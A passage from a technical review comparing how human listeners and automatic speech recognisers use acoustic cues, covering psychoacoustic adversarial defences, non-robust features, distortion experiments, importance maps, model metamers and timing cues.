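| 2% | −34 dB | 78.6% |
| 4% | −28 dB | 70.2% |
| 8% | −22 dB | 57.2% |
| 16% | −16 dB | 47.4% |
| 32% | −10 dB | 37.8% |

Accuracy fell steadily as the training speech lost more of its faint components, but this does not necessarily contradict Dompteur, because the five retrained models were trained on altered speech and tested on intact speech. They may have done badly because the deleted components are useful, or because intact speech contains sounds that were missing from their training. The deletion may also have made the training speech harder to learn from. At the 32 per cent threshold, it removed everything more than 10 decibels below a recording's strongest component, probably including most consonants.

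The researchers did not report each model's accuracy on speech with the same deletions as its training data. They tested the models on altered recordings, but grouped the results by distortion instead of by threshold. If the 2 per cent model scored about 85 per cent on speech with matching deletions, the deleted sound would be unnecessary, as the inaudible sound nearly was for Dompteur. *Attacks as Defenses* later matched training and test speech, but its recordings also had their strongest frequencies clipped.

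Dompteur shows that training on filtered speech need not harm a recogniser's performance on ordinary speech, since its WER on the two kinds of speech differed by no more than 0.3 points. But its filter was much gentler than the one in the 2019 test and followed the limits of hearing, whereas the 2019 test applied the same threshold to loud vowels and soft consonants.

The size of the 2019 test is also unclear. The paper describes 20 recordings for each of ten keywords, but no number of correct answers out of 200 gives 78.6 per cent. If there were about 200 recordings, the drop from 85 to 78.6 per cent could be due to chance, but the drop to 37.8 per cent could not. The paper calls the experiment preliminary and warns against drawing trends from it.

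### Patterns that predict well and mean nothing to people

Eisenhofer's group based Dompteur on an idea from image recognition. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that classifiers are easy to fool because they learn patterns that predict the right answer but that people cannot see. Training does not favour a cat's ears over an equally predictive pattern in the fine texture of the image.

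They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

where E is the average over the data. It is robust if it still agrees after the most harmful change δ that the rules allow:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

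A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. It helps on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can turn it against the classifier.

By this definition, the score s = a + 10b in the earlier example is useful and non-robust, even though the masked component b predicts nothing. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition allows such combinations, so they ran an experiment in which only patterns that predict by themselves could succeed.

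The researchers took ordinary photographs, chose a wrong class at random for each, and changed the photograph very slightly so that an existing classifier reported that class. They then gave it that class as its label, so a photograph that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". A new classifier trained on these images achieved good accuracy on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. The visible content of the training images had no useful connection with their labels, so the new classifier must have learned from the tiny changes, and what it learned also applied to real photographs.

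The same test would reveal the flaw in the example recogniser. An attacker would set b to −0.2 in recordings labelled "no" and 0.2 in recordings labelled "yes". A new recogniser would learn to use b, but it would do no better than chance on natural speech, where b is random.

Ilyas and colleagues cite examples of successful attacks that do not use predictive patterns. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) adds that some non-robust features are closely tied to things people recognise, while others are accidents of the dataset. Speech could contain both kinds. Faint overtones come from the same voice as the louder sounds and would vary with them, whereas the telltale silences in the ASVspoof data were accidental.

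*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may fail to use such patterns because their senses are not sharp enough or because they cannot make sense of what they perceive. In speech, the first reason applies to masked sound. The 2019 hypothesis also allows for sounds that people hear but do not use.

No one appears to have published a speech version of the mislabelling experiment. Researchers would add masked sound to recordings until a recogniser returned randomly chosen wrong words, train a new recogniser on those recordings with the wrong words as labels, and test it on ordinary speech. If the new recogniser identified ordinary words correctly, that would show that inaudible patterns in natural speech predict words. This would be compatible with Dompteur's results, because masked sound could duplicate information about a word that the audible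 sound provides.

### Recent defences

Few researchers seem to have followed Dompteur in training recognisers on audible sound alone. Most of the audio defences for recognisers listed in the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) detect suspicious recordings, clean them before transcription or compare several transcripts. *Revisiting Acoustic Features for Robust ASR* (2024) instead changed the features that recognisers receive. It compared transformer-based recognisers trained on features modelled on hearing with ones trained on the usual MFCCs and mel-band energies. Two of the features modelled on hearing were the most robust.

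*Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) proposes a defence for voice assistants that listen and talk at the same time. It adds random noise shaped to fit the masking threshold, so the noise falls in the same inaudible parts of the sound as a hidden attack. Because it adds sound there rather than removing it, as Dompteur does, it should not create unfamiliar gaps. The paper still describes training on attacked examples as the strongest defence in practice, and warns that attackers can get around methods that only clean the recording.

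A test on detectors of fake speech suggests that the kind of training matters. *Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters* (2026) made detectors fail by using filters, which change the strength of different frequencies. Training a detector against such filters cut its equal error rate under attack from 14.0 to 6.9 per cent, but raised its error rate on unattacked speech. On real-world recordings, training against filters gave some protection from them, but training against added noise gave none.

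The unfamiliar-input explanation predicts the same pattern for speech recognisers. The evidence is indirect, because detecting fake speech is a different task. The researchers also tried only one version of the noise training and did not tune it.

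## Comparing people and recognisers on distorted speech

An attacker looks for any change to the sound that causes errors in a particular recogniser. A successful attack shows how badly the recogniser can fail, but not how differently it and a listener respond to distortion in general. Psychologists distort speech to learn what listeners need from it. When researchers test a recogniser on the same distortions, they are using changes that were not chosen to make it fail.

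### Equal scores and shared errors

If a recogniser and a listener both get 80 per cent of words right, they may be using the same parts of the sound or quite different ones. It helps to know which words each got wrong. Suppose they receive the same 100 words. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on about 64 words and both wrong on about 4, so their results would match on 68. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

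κ = (c − c₀) / (1 − c₀)

Here c is the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong, and c₀ is the share expected by chance. If their results match on 90 words, κ is (0.90 − 0.68) / 0.32, or 0.69. If they match on 68, κ is zero, although the two scores are still identical.

People and recognisers can have a high κ without using the same cues, because a mumbled word is hard to recognise from any cue. To identify the cues, an experimenter has to destroy or cover particular parts of the sound and see whose recognition gets worse.

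### Distortions that affect people and machines alike

Adolfi and colleagues compared people with four recognisers: the recurrent DeepSpeech, the convolutional Silero, and two transformers. One transformer, fairseq-S2T, takes mel-band energies as input, and the other, wav2vec 2.0, takes the raw waveform. All four got roughly 80 per cent of the words right in unaltered LibriSpeech recordings. The researchers then distorted the recordings in seven ways, at many strengths. The table describes the five distortions that had similar effects on people and machines.

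| Distortion | Method | What it destroys | Effect on people and machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | Put the samples in each short piece into random order | The order of the samples and the local spectrum | Recognition falls quickly, and the machines fail at pieces of about 2 ms |
| Local reversal | Play each short piece backwards | The order of events within the piece, but not the strength of its frequencies | People understand everything with pieces of 5 to 50 ms and something beyond 100 ms, and the machines follow a similar curve |
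| Time warping | Speed up or slow down the speech without changing its pitch | Normal durations | Speeding up does more harm than slowing down |
| Mosaic | Average the energy within blocks of time and frequency, like the pixels of a coarse picture, and fill the blocks with noise | Any detail finer than a block | Recognition survives longer blocks than it does with local reversal |
| Chimaera | Split speech and noise into frequency bands, then combine the slow loudness changes of one with the fine structure of the other | Either the fine structure of the speech or its loudness changes | Using more bands helps if the speech supplies the loudness changes, and hurts if it supplies the fine structure |

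Shuffling is so harmful because a 2-millisecond piece lasts only one cycle of a 500-hertz tone, so randomising the samples within it scrambles most of the frequencies that carry formants. Reversal does not change the strength of those frequencies. The hidden commands of 2019 also used local reversal, though of pieces much shorter than a frame. The listening results show that local reversal can leave speech intelligible.

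Adolfi and colleagues took the shape of people's performance from published experiments, rather than testing listeners themselves, and looked by eye for the same shape in the machines' results. The listeners had heard different recordings from the machines, and in some experiments only single words. The study can therefore show that people and machines begin to fail at similar settings, but not that they get the same number of words right, let alone the same words.

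The researchers also caution that similar curves may show only where the information in speech is. They compare this to a set of pictures whose content always appears in the same places. Covering those places would harm any system that recognises the pictures, however it works.

Even this weaker conclusion matters for the 2019 hypothesis. Mosaic speech and one kind of chimaera destroy nearly all of the fine structure but keep the broad loudness changes, from which people can still understand speech. A recogniser that depended heavily on fine structure should have failed much sooner than people do. The four recognisers did not, although a loss that was equally large at every setting could have gone unnoticed because it would not change the shape of a curve.

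These results also show that unfamiliar input alone does not make a recogniser fail. The recognisers had not been trained on mosaics or reversed pieces, and some of the distorted recordings lay well outside the natural range of sparsity, but the recognisers still transcribed many of them. An explanation based on unfamiliarity therefore needs to specify which kinds of unfamiliar input cause failure.

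### Interrupted speech

Recognisers handled interrupted speech differently from people and from one another. Adolfi and colleagues replaced half of each recording with silence, or covered it with noise, in pieces of between 2 milliseconds and 2 seconds. People do moderately badly with long interruptions and recover almost completely with shorter ones. Some of the recognisers got worse as the noisy pieces shrank from 1,000 to 100 milliseconds, about where people do well. They recovered quickly as the pieces shrank further, and did best at 50 milliseconds or less.

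The recogniser most like people was wav2vec 2.0. Its developers first trained it on speech without transcripts, hiding stretches of its internal representation and rewarding it for identifying what belonged there. This practice could plausibly make interruptions less disruptive, which would fit the unfamiliar-input explanation. But wav2vec 2.0 also differs from the others in its input and design, and the study did not test the effect of each difference separately. Adolfi's group cites a parallel study by Weerts and co-workers (2021), which used other distortions and also found this model the most similar to people.

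Comparing silent and noisy interruptions could repeat, for gaps in time, the noise test that Abdullah's group ran on deleted frequencies. The noise was 9 decibels stronger than the speech, or about eight times its energy, so little speech survived underneath, and a recording with noisy interruptions contained only slightly more evidence about the words than one with silent interruptions. If a recogniser did clearly better with the noise, the silence itself must have been part of the problem. Adolfi and colleagues plotted both conditions but did not make this comparison. Machines also differed from people when the interruptions were noisy, so empty stretches cannot be the only source of the difference.

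### Fast speech with silences put back

People and recognisers differed most on repackaged speech. To make it, an experimenter cuts a recording into pieces, speeds up each piece without changing its pitch, and adds silence after it. For example, 250 milliseconds of speech compressed by a factor of three lasts 83 milliseconds, and adding 167 milliseconds of silence restores the original pace.

People understand heavily compressed speech poorly, but they do much better when silences are inserted between pieces of it. They do best when the silences restore roughly the time that compression removed, and get worse again when the silences are longer. All four recognisers, however, made steadily more errors as the silences grew, at every combination of compression and piece length tested.

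Inserting silence into compressed speech removes none of the speech and adds no information about the words. The recognisers' additional errors therefore cannot come from missing parts of the speech, so reliance on sounds that people do not need does not explain them. People understand the compressed speech better when the silences give them more time or a more natural rhythm, so it must still contain enough evidence to identify the words.

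Adolfi and colleagues describe several theories of why silence helps people. One is that it makes the rises and falls in loudness more like those of ordinary speech. Another is that brain rhythms of a few cycles per second divide speech into manageable parts, and the silences bring the parts back into step with these rhythms. A third is that the auditory system processes sound over two time spans at once, roughly 25 to 50 and 150 to 250 milliseconds, and can rely on the longer one when the shorter is distorted.

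Since the recognisers have no such mechanisms, the researchers conclude that more training or larger models would not remove the difference, and that the design may have to change. This goes beyond their evidence, because they did not train any recogniser on repackaged speech. All four had learned from audiobooks, in which regular silences within words presumably never occur. A recogniser might easily learn to skip such silences with training, but that would not explain why people need no such practice.

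### Mapping the parts of a word that matter

A more direct test of the 2019 hypothesis would map which parts of a recording people need and which parts a recogniser needs, then compare the maps. Trinh and Mandel did this in *Directly comparing the listening strategies of humans and machines* by covering speech with noise that had random holes in it. Mandel (2016) had tried the method on an older type of recogniser in a conference paper with the same title.

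For listeners, the noise was 24 decibels stronger than the speech, about 250 times its energy, which hid the words completely. Inside each hole, or "bubble", the noise dropped by up to 80 decibels and exposed a patch of speech up to 350 milliseconds long and several frequency bands high. The researchers mixed each sentence with hundreds of random bubble patterns. If people tended to recognise a sentence when a patch was exposed and miss it when that patch was covered, the patch probably held a cue they used.

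For every frequency f and time t, they calculated the correlation

c(f, t) = ((m₁ − m₀) / s) · √(n₀n₁ / (n₀ + n₁)²)

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of mixtures that the listener got right and wrong, m₁ and m₀ are the average exposure of that point in each group, and s is the standard deviation of the exposure. Suppose that 200 mixtures were right and 200 wrong, with average exposures of 0.32 and 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Then c is 0.12 / 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.15. The map included points whose correlation was statistically significant at the 0.01 level, and with 400 mixtures a correlation of about 0.13 is enough.

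The eight sentences came from GRID, a collection of short artificial commands such as "Bin red in E two again". One experienced listener judged 1,600 mixtures and three newcomers judged another 1,600 between them, choosing each time from the eight sentences. The researchers adjusted the number of bubbles to keep people's accuracy moderate. They made maps for two recognisers, one using a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), an older statistical model of sounds, and one using a neural network. Both recognisers needed much milder noise than people did to reach about 50 per cent accuracy.

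People's maps mostly contained features that phoneticians already considered important, such as the gliding start of "red" and "white", the burst at the start of "two" and the first hiss of "six". People did not consistently use the final hiss of "six", although it was nearly as strong as the first.

The older recogniser's maps looked very different from people's. For "zero", they covered a range from 4,000 to 8,000 Hz where the speech had little energy, while people used a strong region below 1,000 Hz. The neural network's maps were much closer to people's and shared several of the strong low-frequency regions, but they lacked some cues that people used, such as the sudden onset of energy above 3,000 Hz in "two" and in one recording of "six". The researchers also measured the overlap of two maps by dividing the area that both cover by the area that at least one covers.

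The errors fit this last difference. The table shows what people and the neural recogniser made of the two sentences that contain "six".

| Sentence played | Right, people | Right, recogniser | People's commonest mistake | Recogniser's commonest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin red in K six again | 269 of 400 | 189 of 400 | white, R, six (33 times) | red, E, two (114 times) |
| Bin white in R six again | 250 of 399 | 103 of 400 | red, K, six (54 times) | white, L, two (94 times) |

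For both sentences, people's most common wrong answer kept the "six" and changed the colour, while the recogniser's kept the colour and lost the "six". Across all wrong answers to the two sentences, people kept the "six" in 87 of 280 (31 per cent) and the recogniser in 74 of 508 (15 per cent). An overall score would not show this difference. The evidence is not conclusive, because people and the recogniser received different mixtures. Trinh and Mandel had also weighted the recogniser's eight options so that it would choose each about equally often, which must have influenced its mistakes.

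A bubble map shows where noise does harm, but not whether the recogniser needs the sound there. The older recogniser's map therefore doesn't establish that it uses faint parts of speech that people ignore, as Abdullah and colleagues described. Trinh and Mandel suggest that this recogniser used the overall shape of the spectrum, including the lack of energy next to a formant. Noise in a quiet region spoils that shape, but deleting the little sound there might do no harm, because it would only make the region quieter. This could be one reason why Sphinx, also an older statistical recogniser, withstood deletion better than the neural Deep Speech 1 in 2019.

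The maps have other limits as a test of the hypothesis. The patches are too large to show fine detail. People listened in much heavier noise than the machines did, and might have used more of the sound in milder noise. Each map also involves testing thousands of points, so about 1 per cent of the unimportant ones will pass the threshold by chance. When the neural recogniser chose from all 64,000 possible GRID sentences instead of eight, its maps gained several faint high-frequency regions. One region that supposedly helped it recognise "six" came before the first word of the sentence. The researchers call this unreasonable, and it may well be a chance result.

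Recognisers can be tested on far more mixtures than people can. *Large scale evaluation of importance maps in automatic speech recognition* (2020) extended the method to 100 sentences from real meetings, with 1,000 mixtures of each, but tested only a recogniser.

### Information that people leave unused

Two studies of simpler tasks suggest that speech contains usable information that people do not use. *Information Loss in the Human Auditory System* (2018) compared listeners with mathematically optimal classifiers at identifying which of ten words was spoken in noise. The classifiers reached 50 per cent accuracy at a signal-to-noise ratio about 8 decibels lower than people did, which means with roughly six times as much noise energy.

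*A microscopic investigation of the effect of random envelope fluctuations* (2024) measured which points in time and frequency affected judgments of phonemes in noise. A computer model of hearing used many more points than the human participants did on the same task.

Neither machine was a trained speech recogniser, and a classifier that only has to separate ten words can use accidental differences that would not help with ordinary speech. These results show that the information is there for a machine to use, so the 2019 hypothesis is possible. They do not show that a recogniser trained on large amounts of varied speech uses this information, or that it would fail without it.

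### Sounds that one network treats as the same

In all of these methods, the experimenter chooses a distortion in advance. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the network to determine the sound. A metamer is a stimulus that differs physically from another but produces the same response. For example, different mixtures of light can look the same colour to people.

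To make a metamer for a network, the researchers recorded the activations that a natural clip produced at one stage of the network. They then gradually adjusted random noise until it produced almost the same activations at that stage. Every later stage must also respond in nearly the same way, because it receives no other input. The researchers accepted a metamer only if its activations matched the natural clip's far more closely than two random clips' activations match each other, and if the network classified the metamer and the natural clip as the same word. The metamer can differ from the natural clip in any information the network has discarded by that stage, so a person who needs any of that information will struggle to recognise the metamer.

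Their two auditory networks started from a simulation of the inner ear and identified the word in the middle of a two-second clip. Twenty listeners did the same task, choosing from 793 words, so a guess would almost never be right. People recognised metamers from the early stages well, but did worse with each later group of stages. Metamers from the late stages sounded like noise, and people nearly always misidentified them, even though the networks recognised them as well as natural speech.

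This resembles the hidden voice commands, but the mismatch arises at a later stage. Hidden commands exploited the information lost when software turns sound into features. Here, people could still recognise speech from the early features, but the learned stages discarded information they needed. The listening task was demanding, however, and the two-choice tests that Lepori and Firestone used on hidden commands might show that people also get some information from late-stage metamers.

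Feather's group then tried adversarial training, in which the software finds a small change to each training example that would make the network fail, and trains the network to give the right answer anyway. Applying these changes to the waveform made the metamers easier for people to recognise in four of five comparisons, and applying them to the output of the simulated ear helped more. Random changes of the same size did not bring the same benefit. Even the best networks still produced metamers from their late stages that people found much harder to recognise than natural speech.

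Other networks usually failed on the same metamers as people. Across 144 stages of the auditory networks, the metamers that people recognised best were also the ones other networks recognised best. Much of the mismatch with people is therefore specific to each network rather than common to machines in general.

This fits poorly with the 2019 hypothesis, which proposes a weakness common to many recognisers. A metamer does show that a network can identify a word from a pattern that means nothing to a listener. But if each network responds to different patterns, they cannot explain why deletion harms all recognisers at similar strengths. A better explanation would be that deletion removes sound that any system needs, or creates gaps that are new to all of them. However, Feather and colleagues used networks that classify single words, and recognisers that transcribe whole sentences might have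 more in common with one another.

### Comparisons with the brain

Researchers have also compared networks' activations directly with brain recordings. *Human brain and AI speech recognition decode speech in similar step-by-step stages*, a report by Columbia University, describes a study in which 15 epilepsy patients with electrodes in their auditory cortex listened to 30 minutes of stories. The researchers found similar stages of processing in the patients' brains and in recurrent recognisers.

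Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Alignment between Deep Neural Networks and Human Brain in Speech Processing*, used scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of 20 people listening to talks in street or playground noise as strong as the speech. They compared this activity with AV-HuBERT, a recogniser that takes both sound and video. Its early layers matched brain responses to loudness best, and its deeper layers matched responses to words. Training it on noisy recordings strengthened the match.

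One result suggests that the similarity may have little to do with recognising words. The video showed the noisy scene, not the speaker's face. When the researchers paired the same speech and noise with a video of a different scene, the similarity disappeared from every layer of the retrained network, so at least some of it must have depended on the background.

In Feather and colleagues' study, too, how well a network predicted activity across the auditory cortex was not significantly related to how well people recognised its metamers. Two systems can process sound in comparable stages and still keep different details of it at each stage.

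### Noise and competing voices

In older comparisons, people did much better than recognisers in noise. Trinh and Mandel cite a 2018 study in which speakers moved about in a noisy room. The recogniser needed a signal-to-noise ratio 12 decibels higher than people needed to get half of the words right. In another study, from 2011, a recogniser needed 13 decibels more than people on speech that varied in accent and dialect. People therefore tolerated 16 to 20 times as much noise energy as the recognisers.

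*Moravec's Paradox* (2025) reports that a large gap remains between people and recognisers. People got 80 per cent of key words right when the noise was as strong as the speech, while a recent transformer recogniser had an error rate above 80 per cent in heavy noise. The recogniser also mixed up the words of two people talking at once. The comparison is rough because the study tested only nine volunteers and took some of its human figures from earlier research. The gap also depends greatly on the conditions, since Whisper made few errors in the milder hospital noise that Chondhekar and colleagues used.

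In *Moravec's Paradox*, separating the voices with other software before transcription greatly improved the recogniser's results. The mixed recording must therefore have contained much of the information the recogniser needed, but the recogniser failed to use it, as with repackaged speech.

Training on the right task may bring a network's errors closer to people's. Griffith, Hess and McDermott (2026) trained a network to follow one talker among several, using sound from two simulated ears. They did not train it to imitate people, but it tended to fail in the same conditions as people did. It also predicted effects of attention that nobody had reported, which the researchers then confirmed in listeners. Finding the same conditions hard is better evidence that a network resembles people than having the same average score, but it does not show that they confuse the same words.

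### A timing cue that Whisper does not share

The clearest recent comparison of cues is about timing. The vowel in "peel" tends to last longer than the one in "pill", and listeners judge its length against the speech around it. In *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing*, Tuttösí, Lim and colleagues (2026) used this to make synthetic English easier for non-native speakers to understand, slowing the voice only around words with the longer type of vowel.

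In a test with 32 sentences, 56 French speakers chose which of four words they had heard. Whisper was given the same sentences and 41 similar ones. The table gives the percentage of target words that the listeners and Whisper each got wrong. The figures for people cover only sentences with a single target word, while those for Whisper cover all the sentences.

| Timing of the speech | People, longer vowels | People, shorter vowels | Whisper, all target words |
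|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 60.2% | 16.9% | 21.4% |
| Whole sentence slowed | 37.6% | 29.7% | 16.4% |
| Only words with longer vowels slowed | 29.5% | 16.9% | Barely below 21.4% |

Selective slowing helped people most. It halved their errors on the longer vowels without affecting the shorter ones, whereas slowing everything made the shorter vowels harder to identify. Whisper, however, gained most from slowing everything. At normal speed, 29 per cent of Whisper's errors were words outside the pair, such as "peak" for "peel". That share rose to between 68 and 77 per cent with each of the three kinds of slowing tested.

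Tuttösí and colleagues conclude that Whisper does not use duration as people do. This mismatch is the opposite of the one in the 2019 hypothesis, because people use a cue that Whisper largely does not use. However, the evidence from Whisper is weak. Its gain from slowing whole sentences was statistically significant only for sentences with one target word, and only just (p = 0.043).

The listeners in the table were also not native speakers. In clear speech, native speakers identified the words almost perfectly from vowel quality, and changes in timing made no difference. They relied on timing only when the researchers added distortion, echo and crowd noise, or when a word was badly synthesised. Tests in a quiet room alone would not have shown that people need this cue.
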